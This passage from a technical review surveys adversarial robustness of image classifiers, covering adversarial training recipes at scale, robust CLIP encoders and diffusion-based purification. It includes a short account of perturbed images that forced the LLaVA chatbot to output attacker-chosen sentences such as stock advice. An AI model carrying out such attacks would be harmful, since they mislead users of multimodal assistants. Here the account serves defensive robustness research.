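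So there is no good evidence that MeanSparse makes these networks more robust. The figures don't firmly establish that it makes them less robust either, because most of the deficits are well under one point. In July 2026, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* still ranked the MeanSparse Swin-L first on ImageNet with 62.12%, because it uses the AutoAttack figures.

The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 defence, which added a neural ordinary differential equation (a layer that computes its output by solving an equation step by step) to an existing robust network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, compared with 66.58% for the original network. Evaluators then built adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the defence, which lowered its accuracy to 64.20%. When a defence is an addition to a known model, attacking the model without the addition is an easy check that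 can reveal overstated robustness.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy the same network would have had with ordinary training. Bunzel collected that figure for the models in RobustBench. On ImageNet, he compared 30 models with published results for the same architectures and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 8.52 points lower on average (median 7.67).

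The true average loss is probably slightly larger, at about 8.8 points, because the 30 models seem to include the ordinary ResNet-50 that RobustBench lists for comparison. *VanillaBench* gives a mean clean accuracy of 73.12%, which matches the RobustBench figures exactly if that network is included; without it, the mean is 73.01%. Including it would also explain why one supposedly robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, since the usual published accuracy for ResNet-50 is 76.13% and RobustBench measured 76.52%.

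The fast-trained ResNet-50 of Wong and colleagues has the largest loss, 20.51 points. Newer models have higher clean accuracy, averaging 60.25% for those published in 2020, 72.64% for 2022 and 77.35% for 2024. Much of this improvement comes from better architectures, which would also have raised accuracy with ordinary training.

These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources, so the two versions of a network may also differ in training length, data augmentation or image size. For several architectures he deliberately used older published weights. Newer training recipes give higher accuracy, so comparing against them would show a larger loss of accuracy.

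Bunzel also compares the robust models with the best ordinary ImageNet model, CoCa, which has 91.0% accuracy, and finds an average difference of 17.88 points. This comparison is less informative about how much robustness reduces accuracy, because CoCa is much larger and was trained on billions of additional images. Most of the difference could come from size and data.

Whether robustness is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a robust model has 78.6% accuracy on clean inputs and 59.7% under attack, and an ordinary version would have 87% and 0%. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall once more than about 12% of its inputs are adversarial. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a developer may care much more about the ones an attacker can choose.

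### Other weaknesses of robust models

A model that resists small worst-case changes may not resist ordinary image damage. RobustBench also ranks ImageNet models on images altered by noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions. A WideResNet-50-2 trained against ℓ∞ attacks classifies 36.09% of these correctly, compared with 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The robust network is also less accurate on clean images, and each network's accuracy on corrupted images is a little over half its clean accuracy. Adversarial training therefore gave no clear advantage here, even though the robust network is larger.

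Robust models can also be badly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right. On CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* reports an average calibration error of 21% for ℓ∞-robust models, versus 4% for an ordinary model. Most of the robust models were underconfident. Rescaling their logits removed most of the error without changing any predictions, so poor calibration is much easier to fix than lost accuracy.

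### Do robust classifiers see what people see?

If adversarial training made networks rely on the same features as people, networks and people should also agree about ambiguous images. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images designed to make robust classifiers disagree.

They used the four networks in the earlier AutoAttack table, all trained on 3-step PGD at ε = 4/255. For each image, they chose two networks and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched for an input to the image generator BigGAN that would produce an image one network confidently classified as "lion" and the other as "race car". The search did not use the classifiers' gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. They produced 1,008 images, three for each combination of the six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes.

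Sixty people each judged 168 of these images, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence. Ten people judged each image. On images designed to separate it from another network, each network agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

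This result is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the average over all four had to be 50% however good they were. The two networks always give opposite answers to an image designed to separate them, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. One network could still have scored well above the others. Reznik and colleagues showed in simulations that a network that matched people's judgments would have reached about 86%. The experiment shows that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgment than the rest.

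A better test used 17 other RobustBench models that were not used to make the images. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants' answers matched each other 81.3% of the time. The study design does not guarantee this 14-point gap (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Models with higher accuracy under PGD did not match participants significantly more often, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

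These results are consistent with the models' measured robustness, because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated images can be far outside that region. The study included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it cannot show whether adversarial training moved the models closer to human judgment or further away.

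## Larger models and a billion training images

AutoAttack and a fixed set of 5,000 test images let researchers compare ImageNet networks from different papers. On this test at ε = 4/255, a standard adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 from 2020 has 38.1% accuracy. In 2024 a network with a billion parameters reached 71.0%. The basic method hardly changed, and the newer networks still trained against attacks of one to three gradient steps. The improvement came from better training recipes, newer network designs, larger networks and about a thousand times as many images.

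### A better recipe for the same images

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, measured how much each change to the recipe contributed. They trained on ImageNet alone at ε = 4/255, using two steps of APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. The basic recipe started from random weights, varied the training images only by random cropping, and made 50 passes through the data. They then added three changes in turn and ran AutoAttack after each one:

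| Recipe (each row adds to the one above) | ViT-S | ViT-S, convolutional stem | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 31.8% | 34.4% | 37.1% | 37.6% |
| Start from an ordinary trained network | 39.1% | 44.3% | 41.6% | 42.2% |
| Heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| 300 passes instead of 50 | 44.0% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.5% |

ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares of 16×16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. ConvNeXt-T is a small, recent convolutional network. Both are about the size of a ResNet-50.

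Starting from an ordinary trained network added 4.5 to 9.9 points, even though such a network has no robustness. Singh and colleagues suggest that a low loss on clean images helps in the first stages of adversarial training. A better ordinary network did not help further. Starting with weights from ImageNet-21K, a set of about 13 million images that includes ImageNet, changed robust accuracy by less than half a point in either direction.

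Heavy augmentation means distorting training images at random, erasing parts of them, and blending or pasting pairs of them together. Earlier groups found that it made adversarial training on ImageNet collapse or diverge, and it also failed when Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights. With pre-trained weights, it worked at once on ConvNeXt-T, but the transformers needed 300 passes before their accuracy improved.

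The strength of the training attack mattered much less. A ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem scored 46.4% after 50 passes of training with one attack step, and 47.5% with two. With 300 passes, adding a third step raised accuracy from 49.5% to 50.2%. In the 50-pass, one-step run, each training image went through the network 100 times. An earlier ConvNeXt-T recipe without the stem used 220 and reached 44.4%.

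### The convolutional stem

The stem is the part of a network that first reduces the image to a smaller grid of features. ViT-S normally does this in one step, turning each 16×16 square of pixels into a list of numbers independently of its neighbours. A convolutional stem uses four small convolutional layers with overlapping windows. Each layer halves the width and height, so together they give the same reduction (2⁴ = 16). The convolutional stem adds 3.3% to the parameters of ViT-S and 8.1% to its computation.

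With all the other changes already in place, the new stem raised the accuracy of ViT-S under ℓ∞ attack from 44.0% to 48.1%. Accuracy under ℓ2 attack with a limit of 2 rose much more, from 37.5% to 50.4%, though the network had never trained on ℓ2 examples. ConvNeXt-T gained only 0.9 points under ℓ∞ but 10.4 under ℓ2.

A better starting network cannot explain these gains. No pre-trained weights existed for the modified networks, so Singh and colleagues gave them ordinary training for 100 passes through the data before adversarial training. The modified ViT-S then had 79.3% clean accuracy, one percentage point lower than the standard version.

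Robustness gains under one norm also seem partly independent of gains under another. One alternative stem for ViT-S, which shrank the image faster in its early layers, left ℓ∞ accuracy almost unchanged (39.3% against 39.2%) but raised accuracy under ℓ1 attack from 16.5% to 33.2%. On ConvNeXt-T, reducing the first layer's window from 7×7 to 3×3 lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.4 points but raised ℓ2 accuracy by 9.0. Singh and colleagues say they do not know why the stem helps so much under norms the network never trained on.

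### Larger networks and larger test images

The recipe also worked on bigger networks. A ConvNeXt-B with the new stem, which has 89 million parameters, reached 56.3% after 250 passes with three attack steps. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L, with 198 million parameters, reached 57.7%. They used 4,000 separate images to choose which saved version of each network to test, so the choice did not inflate the final score.

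At this size, the stem no longer helped the convolutional network against ℓ∞ attacks. After 50 passes, ConvNeXt-B scored 54.3% without it and 54.4% with it. The stem still raised the score of the transformer ViT-B by 2.6 points.

Singh and colleagues also found that networks trained on 224×224 images were more robust when tested on slightly larger ones. Testing at 256×256 raised the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt-B trained with two attack steps from 56.1% to 57.3%. A larger image gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change, but the extra detail evidently helped the network more. Robustness figures measured at different image sizes are therefore not quite comparable, and the 59.4% sometimes listed for ConvNeXt-L comes from a test at 336×336.

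### Pre-training on small images

The usual method of adversarial training would require far too much compute for a billion images. AdvXL, which Wang and three co-authors introduced in 2024, reduces the compute required by splitting training into two stages.

The first stage is long but uses little compute per image, because it trains on images shrunk to 112×112 with a one-step attack. A ViT-B/16 divides a 224×224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 squares but a 112×112 image into only 49, so each pass takes about a quarter of the compute. Training against a one-step attack takes two passes per image, compared with four for a three-step attack. The second stage is short and uses 224×224 images and a three-step attack.

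The AdvXL team tested these choices with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Robust accuracy in these tests is against 20-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack:

| Images in the first stage | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160×160 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112×112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96×96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
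| Full size, one large block kept | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Full size, random 75% of squares removed | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images to 112×112 cut compute to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Removing three-quarters of each image saved as much compute but lowered robust accuracy by 5.2 or 8.0 points, presumably because a shrunken picture still shows the whole scene. That one-quarter figure seems to cover only the first stage of training. The AdvXL team put the second stage at about 60% of the compute of the small-image first stage, so the whole run would take about 35% as much compute as the full-size version.

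A one-step attack in the first stage worked as well as a stronger one. Final robust accuracy was 52.5% with one step, 52.6% with two and 52.5% with three. One-step training risks a sudden collapse in robustness, but the 20-step test would have revealed it.

The second stage, 20 more passes at full size, raised the score of the network that had trained on 112×112 images from 39.3% to 52.5%. Spending the same extra compute on a longer first stage gave much worse results.

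### Captions in place of labels

Pictures collected from the web come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL uses these captions through CLIP, a method that trains two networks together to match pictures with text. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, or vector, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. For picture i in a batch, with image vector aᵢ and caption vectors bⱼ, the loss is

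−log [ exp(aᵢ · bᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢ · bⱼ / τ) ]

where τ is a learned scaling factor. The fraction is the softmax formula again, with the captions in the batch taking the place of classes. The full loss averages this with a matching term that compares each caption with every picture.

For example, if an attacker alters a picture so that the probability of its own caption falls from 94.6% to 60.4%, the loss rises from 0.06 to 0.50. AdvXL generates perturbations that raise this loss and trains the image encoder to lower it. The text encoder comes from an earlier CLIP-style model and stays frozen, so the caption vectors do not change during training. The second stage returns to ImageNet and its labels.

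### The effects of model size, data and training length

With these savings, the AdvXL team could vary the size of the network, the data and the length of training. Every network in the table had the same second stage on 224×224 images, and robust accuracy is again under 20-step PGD:

| Network | Data | Images processed in the first stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
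|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 256 million | 73.4% | 53.0% | 0.5 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 75.0% | 55.0% | 1.7 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 76.7% | 54.8% | 5.7 |
| ViT-L | + ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% | 1.7 |
| ViT-L | + ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% | 3.4 |
| ViT-H | + ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% | 6.3 |
| ViT-L | + LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% | 8.8 |
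| ViT-H | + DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% | 26.6 |

LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are sets of captioned web images, with about 400 million and 1.3 billion pictures.

On ImageNet alone, a bigger network soon stopped helping. ViT-L gained 2.0 points over ViT-B, but the still larger ViT-H lost 0.2 points while using more than three times the compute of ViT-L. With ImageNet-21K, ViT-H was 2.2 points ahead of ViT-L, so the larger network needed more varied data. (ViT-H also trained on smaller images in that comparison, which should have put it at a disadvantage.)

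The two middle rows for ViT-L show the effects of data and training length separately. Adding ImageNet-21K without longer training gained 1.1 points, and tripling the length of the first stage gained another 2.2. Wang and co-authors also report, without figures, that longer training on ImageNet alone brought diminishing gains. This makes sense, since 256 million images is already 200 passes through ImageNet, whereas 5.12 billion is only about four passes through DataComp-1B.

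The largest gains came with the web-image sets, but training on them was also longer. Moving ViT-H from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B added 7.7 points, but the first stage was 6.5 times as long, and the captions supplied a different kind of supervision. The table does not show how much each change contributed.

ImageNet-21K helped the AdvXL networks, although it had not helped Singh and colleagues, who used it only for ordinary training before adversarial training began. The AdvXL networks trained on attacked versions of the extra images. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that extra images are more useful when the network trains on them adversarially.

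Which architecture was more robust also depended on scale. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B was 1.2 points more robust than ViT-B, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L was 3.7 points more robust than ConvNeXt-L.

### What the 71.0% rests on

The final networks trained on DataComp-1B at only 84×84 pixels, with two attack steps. They then trained on ImageNet, first at 224×224 and then briefly at 336×336. Under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, the ViT-H reached 69.8% accuracy and the billion-parameter ViT-g reached 71.0%, both with 83.9% clean accuracy. The difference in robust accuracy is about 60 of the 5,000 images.

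Swin-L, the strongest earlier network in the AdvXL comparison, scored 59.6%. ViT-g took about 16 times as much compute, and the team estimated that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have multiplied ViT-g's compute by about 20.

Better recognition of clean images explains only part of the improvement. The leading network in RobustBench's table keeps 76% of its correct answers under attack. If ViT-g had kept the same share, its higher clean accuracy would have given it 63.7% robust accuracy, 4 points more than that network. The other 7 points come from ViT-g keeping a larger share, 85%.

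Wang and co-authors measured the 71.0% themselves, and AdvXL was missing from the RobustBench table of May 2026. There is still good reason to take the figure seriously, because they used the standard test and ViT-g is an ordinary transformer with nothing in its design that would obscure gradients. They also released the weights of both networks and a script for repeating the test. An attack designed for these networks could still lower the figure, but earlier networks trained on multi-step attacks showed little sign of such hidden weaknesses.

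### Robustness to other norms

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had warned that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other norms. The following networks all trained only on ℓ∞ examples at 4/255:

| Network | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | ℓ1, ε = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from 2020 | 33.2% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
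| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem, tested at 336×336 | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The warning was right for the ResNet-50, which lost nearly half of its robust accuracy under ℓ2 attack and almost all of it under ℓ1. It applies much less to ViT-g, whose accuracy is nearly the same under ℓ2 as under ℓ∞. ViT-g is also much more robust to ℓ1 attacks than the ResNet-50, but its accuracy is still 24 points lower under ℓ1 than under ℓ∞.

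The perturbation limits help explain this pattern. On a 224×224 image, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 2 changes each colour value by only about 1.3 steps out of 255 if it is spread evenly. ℓ∞ training covers this because its limit is 4 steps, but it never includes large changes to a few values. The ℓ2 limit lets an attacker move only four values from 0 to 1, while the ℓ1 limit of 75 lets the attacker move 75.

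Image size complicates the comparison. On a 336×336 image, the same ℓ2 limit allows an average change of only about 0.9 steps, because the attacker spreads it over more values. Testing the ConvNeXt-L at 336×336 instead of 224×224 raised its ℓ2 accuracy from 47.0% to 56.2% and its ℓ1 accuracy from 22.2% to 33.8%. Singh and colleagues note that the ℓ2 limit should arguably grow with the image, and when they scaled it that way, ℓ2 accuracy improved only marginally.

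The AdvXL paper does not state the image size used in its final tests, though the last training stage suggests 336×336. It reports gains of 14.2 points under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1 over the ConvNeXt-L tested at 336×336, so image size should not have inflated them. Image size may partly explain the gap between ViT-g and the networks tested at 224×224.

### Scale without adversarial training

Ordinary networks have also grown, and many have trained on billions of images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 ordinary networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The six kinds of attack included geometric patterns laid over the picture, altered objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. The attacks used no gradients and had no limit on the size of the change.

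On average, the attacks' success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. At that rate, training on a set a thousand times larger than ImageNet would lower it by less than 10 points. Each tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate by 13.4 points, but the two figures overlap because the models with more data also tended to be larger. Data quality also mattered. The attacks succeeded against the best model, DINOv2-G, 10.3% of the time, slightly less often than against models trained on about 155 times as much data.

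These results show that scale helps with unusual pictures, but they are little evidence about worst-case perturbations. OpenAI trained its original CLIP on 400 million captioned images without adversarial training. The model has 76.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 0% under ℓ∞ attack at 4/255. A huge training set seems to give no protection against such attacks unless the network also trains on adversarial examples.

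Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50s on images covered with geometric patterns. The networks learned to handle patterns of other shapes but not those in new colours. The improvement in ℓ1 and ℓ2 robustness with scale therefore does not guarantee that robustness will carry over to every other kind of change.

### Adversarial pre-training for vision-language models

The 0% for CLIP comes from *Double Visual Defense* (2025). Wang, Xie and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AdvXL, trained a CLIP model called ΔCLIP adversarially from the start. They trained it on DataComp-1B in three stages, with larger images and more attack steps in each. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs.

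ΔCLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels. It classifies a picture zero-shot, by comparing the picture's vector with the text vectors for the 1,000 class names. Its accuracy was 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at ε = 4/255. Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, briefly fine-tune a finished CLIP model against attacks on ImageNet images. Their accuracies under attack were 42.5% and 35.4%.

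The 60.0% is close to the top of RobustBench's table but not directly comparable with the results there. Wang and colleagues ran two 100-step APGD attacks instead of the full AutoAttack, and they tested on 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about ±3 points.

Robustness from fine-tuning on ImageNet alone often did not carry over to other image sets. On a set of car photographs, ΔCLIP kept 88.0% accuracy under attack and FARE kept 12.7%. On satellite images, however, ΔCLIP's accuracy fell from 37.8% on clean images to 5.0% under attack, below the 11.1% that FARE kept.

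Many chatbots that accept pictures use a CLIP-style encoder to read them, so they can inherit the encoder's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary encoder in LLaVA, an open model of this kind, with ΔCLIP. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, a score based on overlap with captions written by people. Under attack at ε = 8/255, the ordinary LLaVA's score fell from 121.7 to 2.6, while the version with ΔCLIP fell from 120.1 to 76.4. Training the whole chatbot on attacked images as well raised the score under attack to 81.3 but lowered the score on clean images to 108.6. On questions about pictures, this extra training raised accuracy under attack by 11.3 points at 8/255 but only 1.4 points at 4/255.

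Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, first checked whether a linear conversion could turn the outputs of robust networks, including AdvXL, into CLIP's vectors. The converted AdvXL networks still recognised many kinds of picture under a weak attack at 1/255, while networks trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did much worse. When they built AdvXL encoders into LLaVA and trained the system, it scored on average 28 CIDEr points higher under strong attack than versions with earlier robust encoders, and 11.7% higher on question answering.

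Malik and colleagues conclude that pre-training on both images and text is the critical factor, and that scale alone is not enough. Their comparison does not fully separate the effect of text from that of scale. The AdvXL networks had trained on captions, but they had also trained on about a thousand times as many different images as the ImageNet-only networks, and they were larger than all of them.

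Both groups tried adversarial training on a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder. Wang and colleagues' model "completely crashed", and Malik and colleagues' model lost accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The same kind of training helped when the encoder was robust. A likely reason is that a language model cannot learn to correct an encoder if a small perturbation can change the encoder's output almost completely.

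### Larger perturbations

The AdvXL results stop at ε = 4/255. Singh and colleagues tested their ConvNeXt-B, trained at 4/255, over a wider range:

| ε | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 75.9% |
| 2/255 | 66.9% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% |
| 6/255 | 43.8% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% |

Each 2/255 increase in the perturbation limit lowered robust accuracy by more than the one before, from 9.0 points at first to 13.4 at the end. Training for the larger limit helped only a little. After 25 extra epochs at 8/255, a ConvNeXt-B that had started with a shorter training run reached 33.2% robust accuracy at that limit and 71.7% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was still clearly better than that of the best earlier network (28.7%) and a ResNet-50 (19.7%).

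The only figures at 16/255 for these large pre-trained models come from attacks that try to force an exact output. Wang and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce one of six exact sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 5,000 attack steps on each of 60 pictures. The ordinary model produced the attacker's sentence every time, even at 4/255, while their most robust version did so 3.3% of the time at 16/255.

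Such a narrowly targeted attack is much easier to withstand than an untargeted one, but it still badly degraded the robust model's captions. For the first two target sentences, the model's CIDEr scores fell from 113.9 and 107.5 at 4/255 to 42.1 and 52.1 at 16/255. An attack meant only to make the captions wrong would probably have lowered the scores further.

Some of the altered pictures at 16/255 also contained visible fragments of the attacker's sentence, although the attack was not designed to write text. Drawing the words into the picture was apparently an effective way to make a robust model output them. Qin and colleagues had noticed something similar in attacked ImageNet pictures at the same limit.

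Such changes may also limit robust accuracy. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research on CIFAR-10 in which robustness grew with model and data size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fooled people too. A similar limit on ImageNet would probably be lower at 16/255 than at 4/255, but measuring it would require showing the attacked images to people.

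## Purifying images before classification

Unlike adversarial training, purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation from each image before classification. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues reduced two ImageNet defences of this kind to 0% accuracy, but researchers tried again once much better image generators became available. The best known of the newer defences, DiffPure, had a reported accuracy of 44.4% on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Stronger tests lowered this to 29.7% or 12.1%, depending on how they handled the defence's randomness.

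### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a filter. DiffPure first adds noise to the image x:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is random noise, t* sets how much of it to add (0 for none, 1 for almost pure noise), and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. DiffPure then runs the diffusion model from t* back to 0 and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

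For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.15. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.79 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 59 on the 0–255 scale, while the attacker can change each colour value by at most 4. The noise is meant to hide the perturbation but leave larger shapes recognisable. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. They did not prove that the distributions are close enough at t* to protect the classifier. Adding more noise brings them closer but eventually erases the object too.

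They ran AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 on 512 ImageNet images and compared DiffPure with the best adversarially trained networks of the same design:

| Classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 64.0% | 37.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| DeiT-S (a small vision transformer) | 73.6% | 43.2% | 66.5% | 35.5% |

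The figures for the adversarially trained DeiT-S come from an earlier paper. DiffPure appeared better on every measure and needed no retraining of the classifier.

### Why the defence is hard to test

A white-box attacker has to differentiate through every denoising step. DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers hundreds of times, so the full computation is thousands of layers deep (Kang, Song and Li, 2023, *DiffAttack*). Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every layer, and at this depth they do not fit in a GPU's memory.

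BPDA with the identity as a stand-in avoids this problem but works badly. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), blurring and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged, but diffusion models substantially change even clean images.

Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation that retraces the denoising process backwards. This avoids storing the intermediate steps in memory, but the solution is only approximate. If the retraced path drifts from the original, the gradient is wrong, which weakens the attack and makes the defence look stronger than it is.

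The defence is also random, so Nie and colleagues used EOT with 20 draws of the noise per step. On CIFAR-10, a version of DiffPure with a deterministic denoising process had 39.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.6% for the random version. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that randomness protects the classifier, but it could also mean that randomness weakened the attack.

Randomness also complicates scoring. Suppose the classifier gets an adversarial image wrong after 20% of purifications. A test that purifies the image once will count it as correctly classified 80% of the time. An attacker who can submit it eight times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁸). If the defender instead purifies it eight times and takes a majority vote, the attack will succeed only about 1% of the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a single purification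 understates the risk from repeated submissions.

### Re-evaluations on CIFAR-10

Most of the re-evaluations used CIFAR-10, where each attack takes much less computation than on ImageNet. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The shortened process fits in memory, so ordinary backpropagation works. They used it to run 200 steps of PGD with 20 noise draws per step.

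Kang and colleagues kept all the denoising steps but stored only the image after each one, then worked backwards, recomputing one step at a time. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in earlier code that used this approach. In one case, rounding could make the recomputed steps use slightly different time values from the original ones. Over DiffPure's 100 steps on CIFAR-10, the resulting error became as large as the gradient. Kassis and colleagues fixed this and also tested repeated purification.

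These are the results for DiffPure at ε = 8/255:

| Evaluation | Attack and scoring | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened process | WideResNet-28-10 | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradients, one purification | WideResNet-28-10 | 48.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues | The same, majority of ten purifications | WideResNet-70-16 | 39.5% |
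| Kassis and colleagues | The same, all ten must be correct | WideResNet-70-16 | 17.2% |

Better gradients account for a drop of more than 20 points. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar figure, 45.8%, from another attack. Accuracy also depended on the attack used. With the shortened process, it was 63.6% under AutoAttack, 17 points higher than under PGD. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaged gradients for these defences, even though AutoAttack is the standard test for ordinary networks.

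MimicDiffusion is a more extreme case. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the original only to guide the process. Its reported accuracy was 92.7%. Kassis and colleagues explain that the attack's gradient has to pass through the guidance, and that the original evaluation left this path out. With the path included, accuracy fell to 25.8% by majority vote and to 2.7% when all 128 purifications had to be classified correctly.

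### Re-evaluations on ImageNet

Lee and Kim found a much smaller drop in accuracy on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 kept 38.7% accuracy, about two points below the original claim. But they ran 20 attack steps, a tenth of the number they used on CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues reported that their attack lowered ImageNet accuracy by over ten points more than earlier attacks did.

Kassis and colleagues ran up to 100 steps with exact gradients and 16 noise draws per step, on 256 images:

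| Classifier | Original claim | Majority of eight purifications | All eight must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 44.4% | 29.7% | 12.1% |
| DeiT-S | 43.2% | 32.8% | 21.1% |

The last column is a harsh measure because the attack checks eight purifications at every step, which gives each image up to 800 chances to fail. Purification sometimes causes the classifier to get an unattacked image wrong, and Kassis and colleagues measured clean accuracy with only one purification, so their figures do not show how many of the failures would have happened without an attack. The majority vote is a fairer measure of what a careful developer could achieve. With 256 images, its margin of error is about ±6 points, so the drop from the original claim is too large to be due to chance.

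The 2018 criticism by Athalye and colleagues therefore still partly applies, because inaccurate gradients had inflated the original figures. But accuracy did not fall to 0% as it had for the earlier ImageNet defences. An ordinary network has almost no accuracy at this limit, so diffusion purification seems to provide some robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

Using a different threat model, Kassis and colleagues did reduce accuracy to 0% on all three ImageNet classifiers they tested with DiffPure, even under majority voting. Their low-frequency attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which noise hides less well. The attack limits an estimate of how different the image looks to people, not the change to each colour value, so the result does not apply to ε = 4/255. *TARO* (2026) reports, for CIFAR-10 only, that a newer purification method withstands this attack much better than standard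 ones.

The samples are small because these tests are slow. On an A100 GPU, one attack step with eight noise draws takes about 75 seconds, so a step with 16 draws takes about 150. At that rate, an attack that never succeeds runs for all 100 steps and takes over four hours per image. If every image took that long, testing the 5,000 images RobustBench uses would take one GPU about 2.4 years. RobustBench excludes random defences anyway.

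Lee and Kim also proposed a defence, which purifies each image eight times in a row and averages over ten such runs. It kept 42.2% accuracy on ImageNet under their 20-step attack. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) note that Lee and Kim never designed an attack specifically for this defence. Räber and colleagues tried one, training a small network to imitate the purifier and using that network's gradients. The attack took about 2,000 GPU-hours, including creating the training data, and failed completely at ε = 8/255, where accuracy was 69% with the attack and 68% without it.

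They then attacked a weakened version of the defence with only nine diffusion steps, which let them compute full gradients. After 50 to 100 PGD steps at ε = 8/255, average accuracy was about 20%, once they had allowed for errors on clean images. The test covered 64 images and took two days on two A100s. It shows the defence is vulnerable at twice the usual limit, but the 42.2% at 4/255 has not been tested as rigorously.

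### Compression as a filter

Räber and colleagues mainly studied a filter that compresses an image and reconstructs it, which takes less computation. Compression discards fine detail and may remove the perturbation too. The transformations that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 included JPEG, but newer compression models are neural networks. Some are trained only to keep the output close to the original image. Others are also trained for realism, meaning that their outputs should look like natural photographs. A realistic model may, for example, fill in a blurred tree with plausible leaves.

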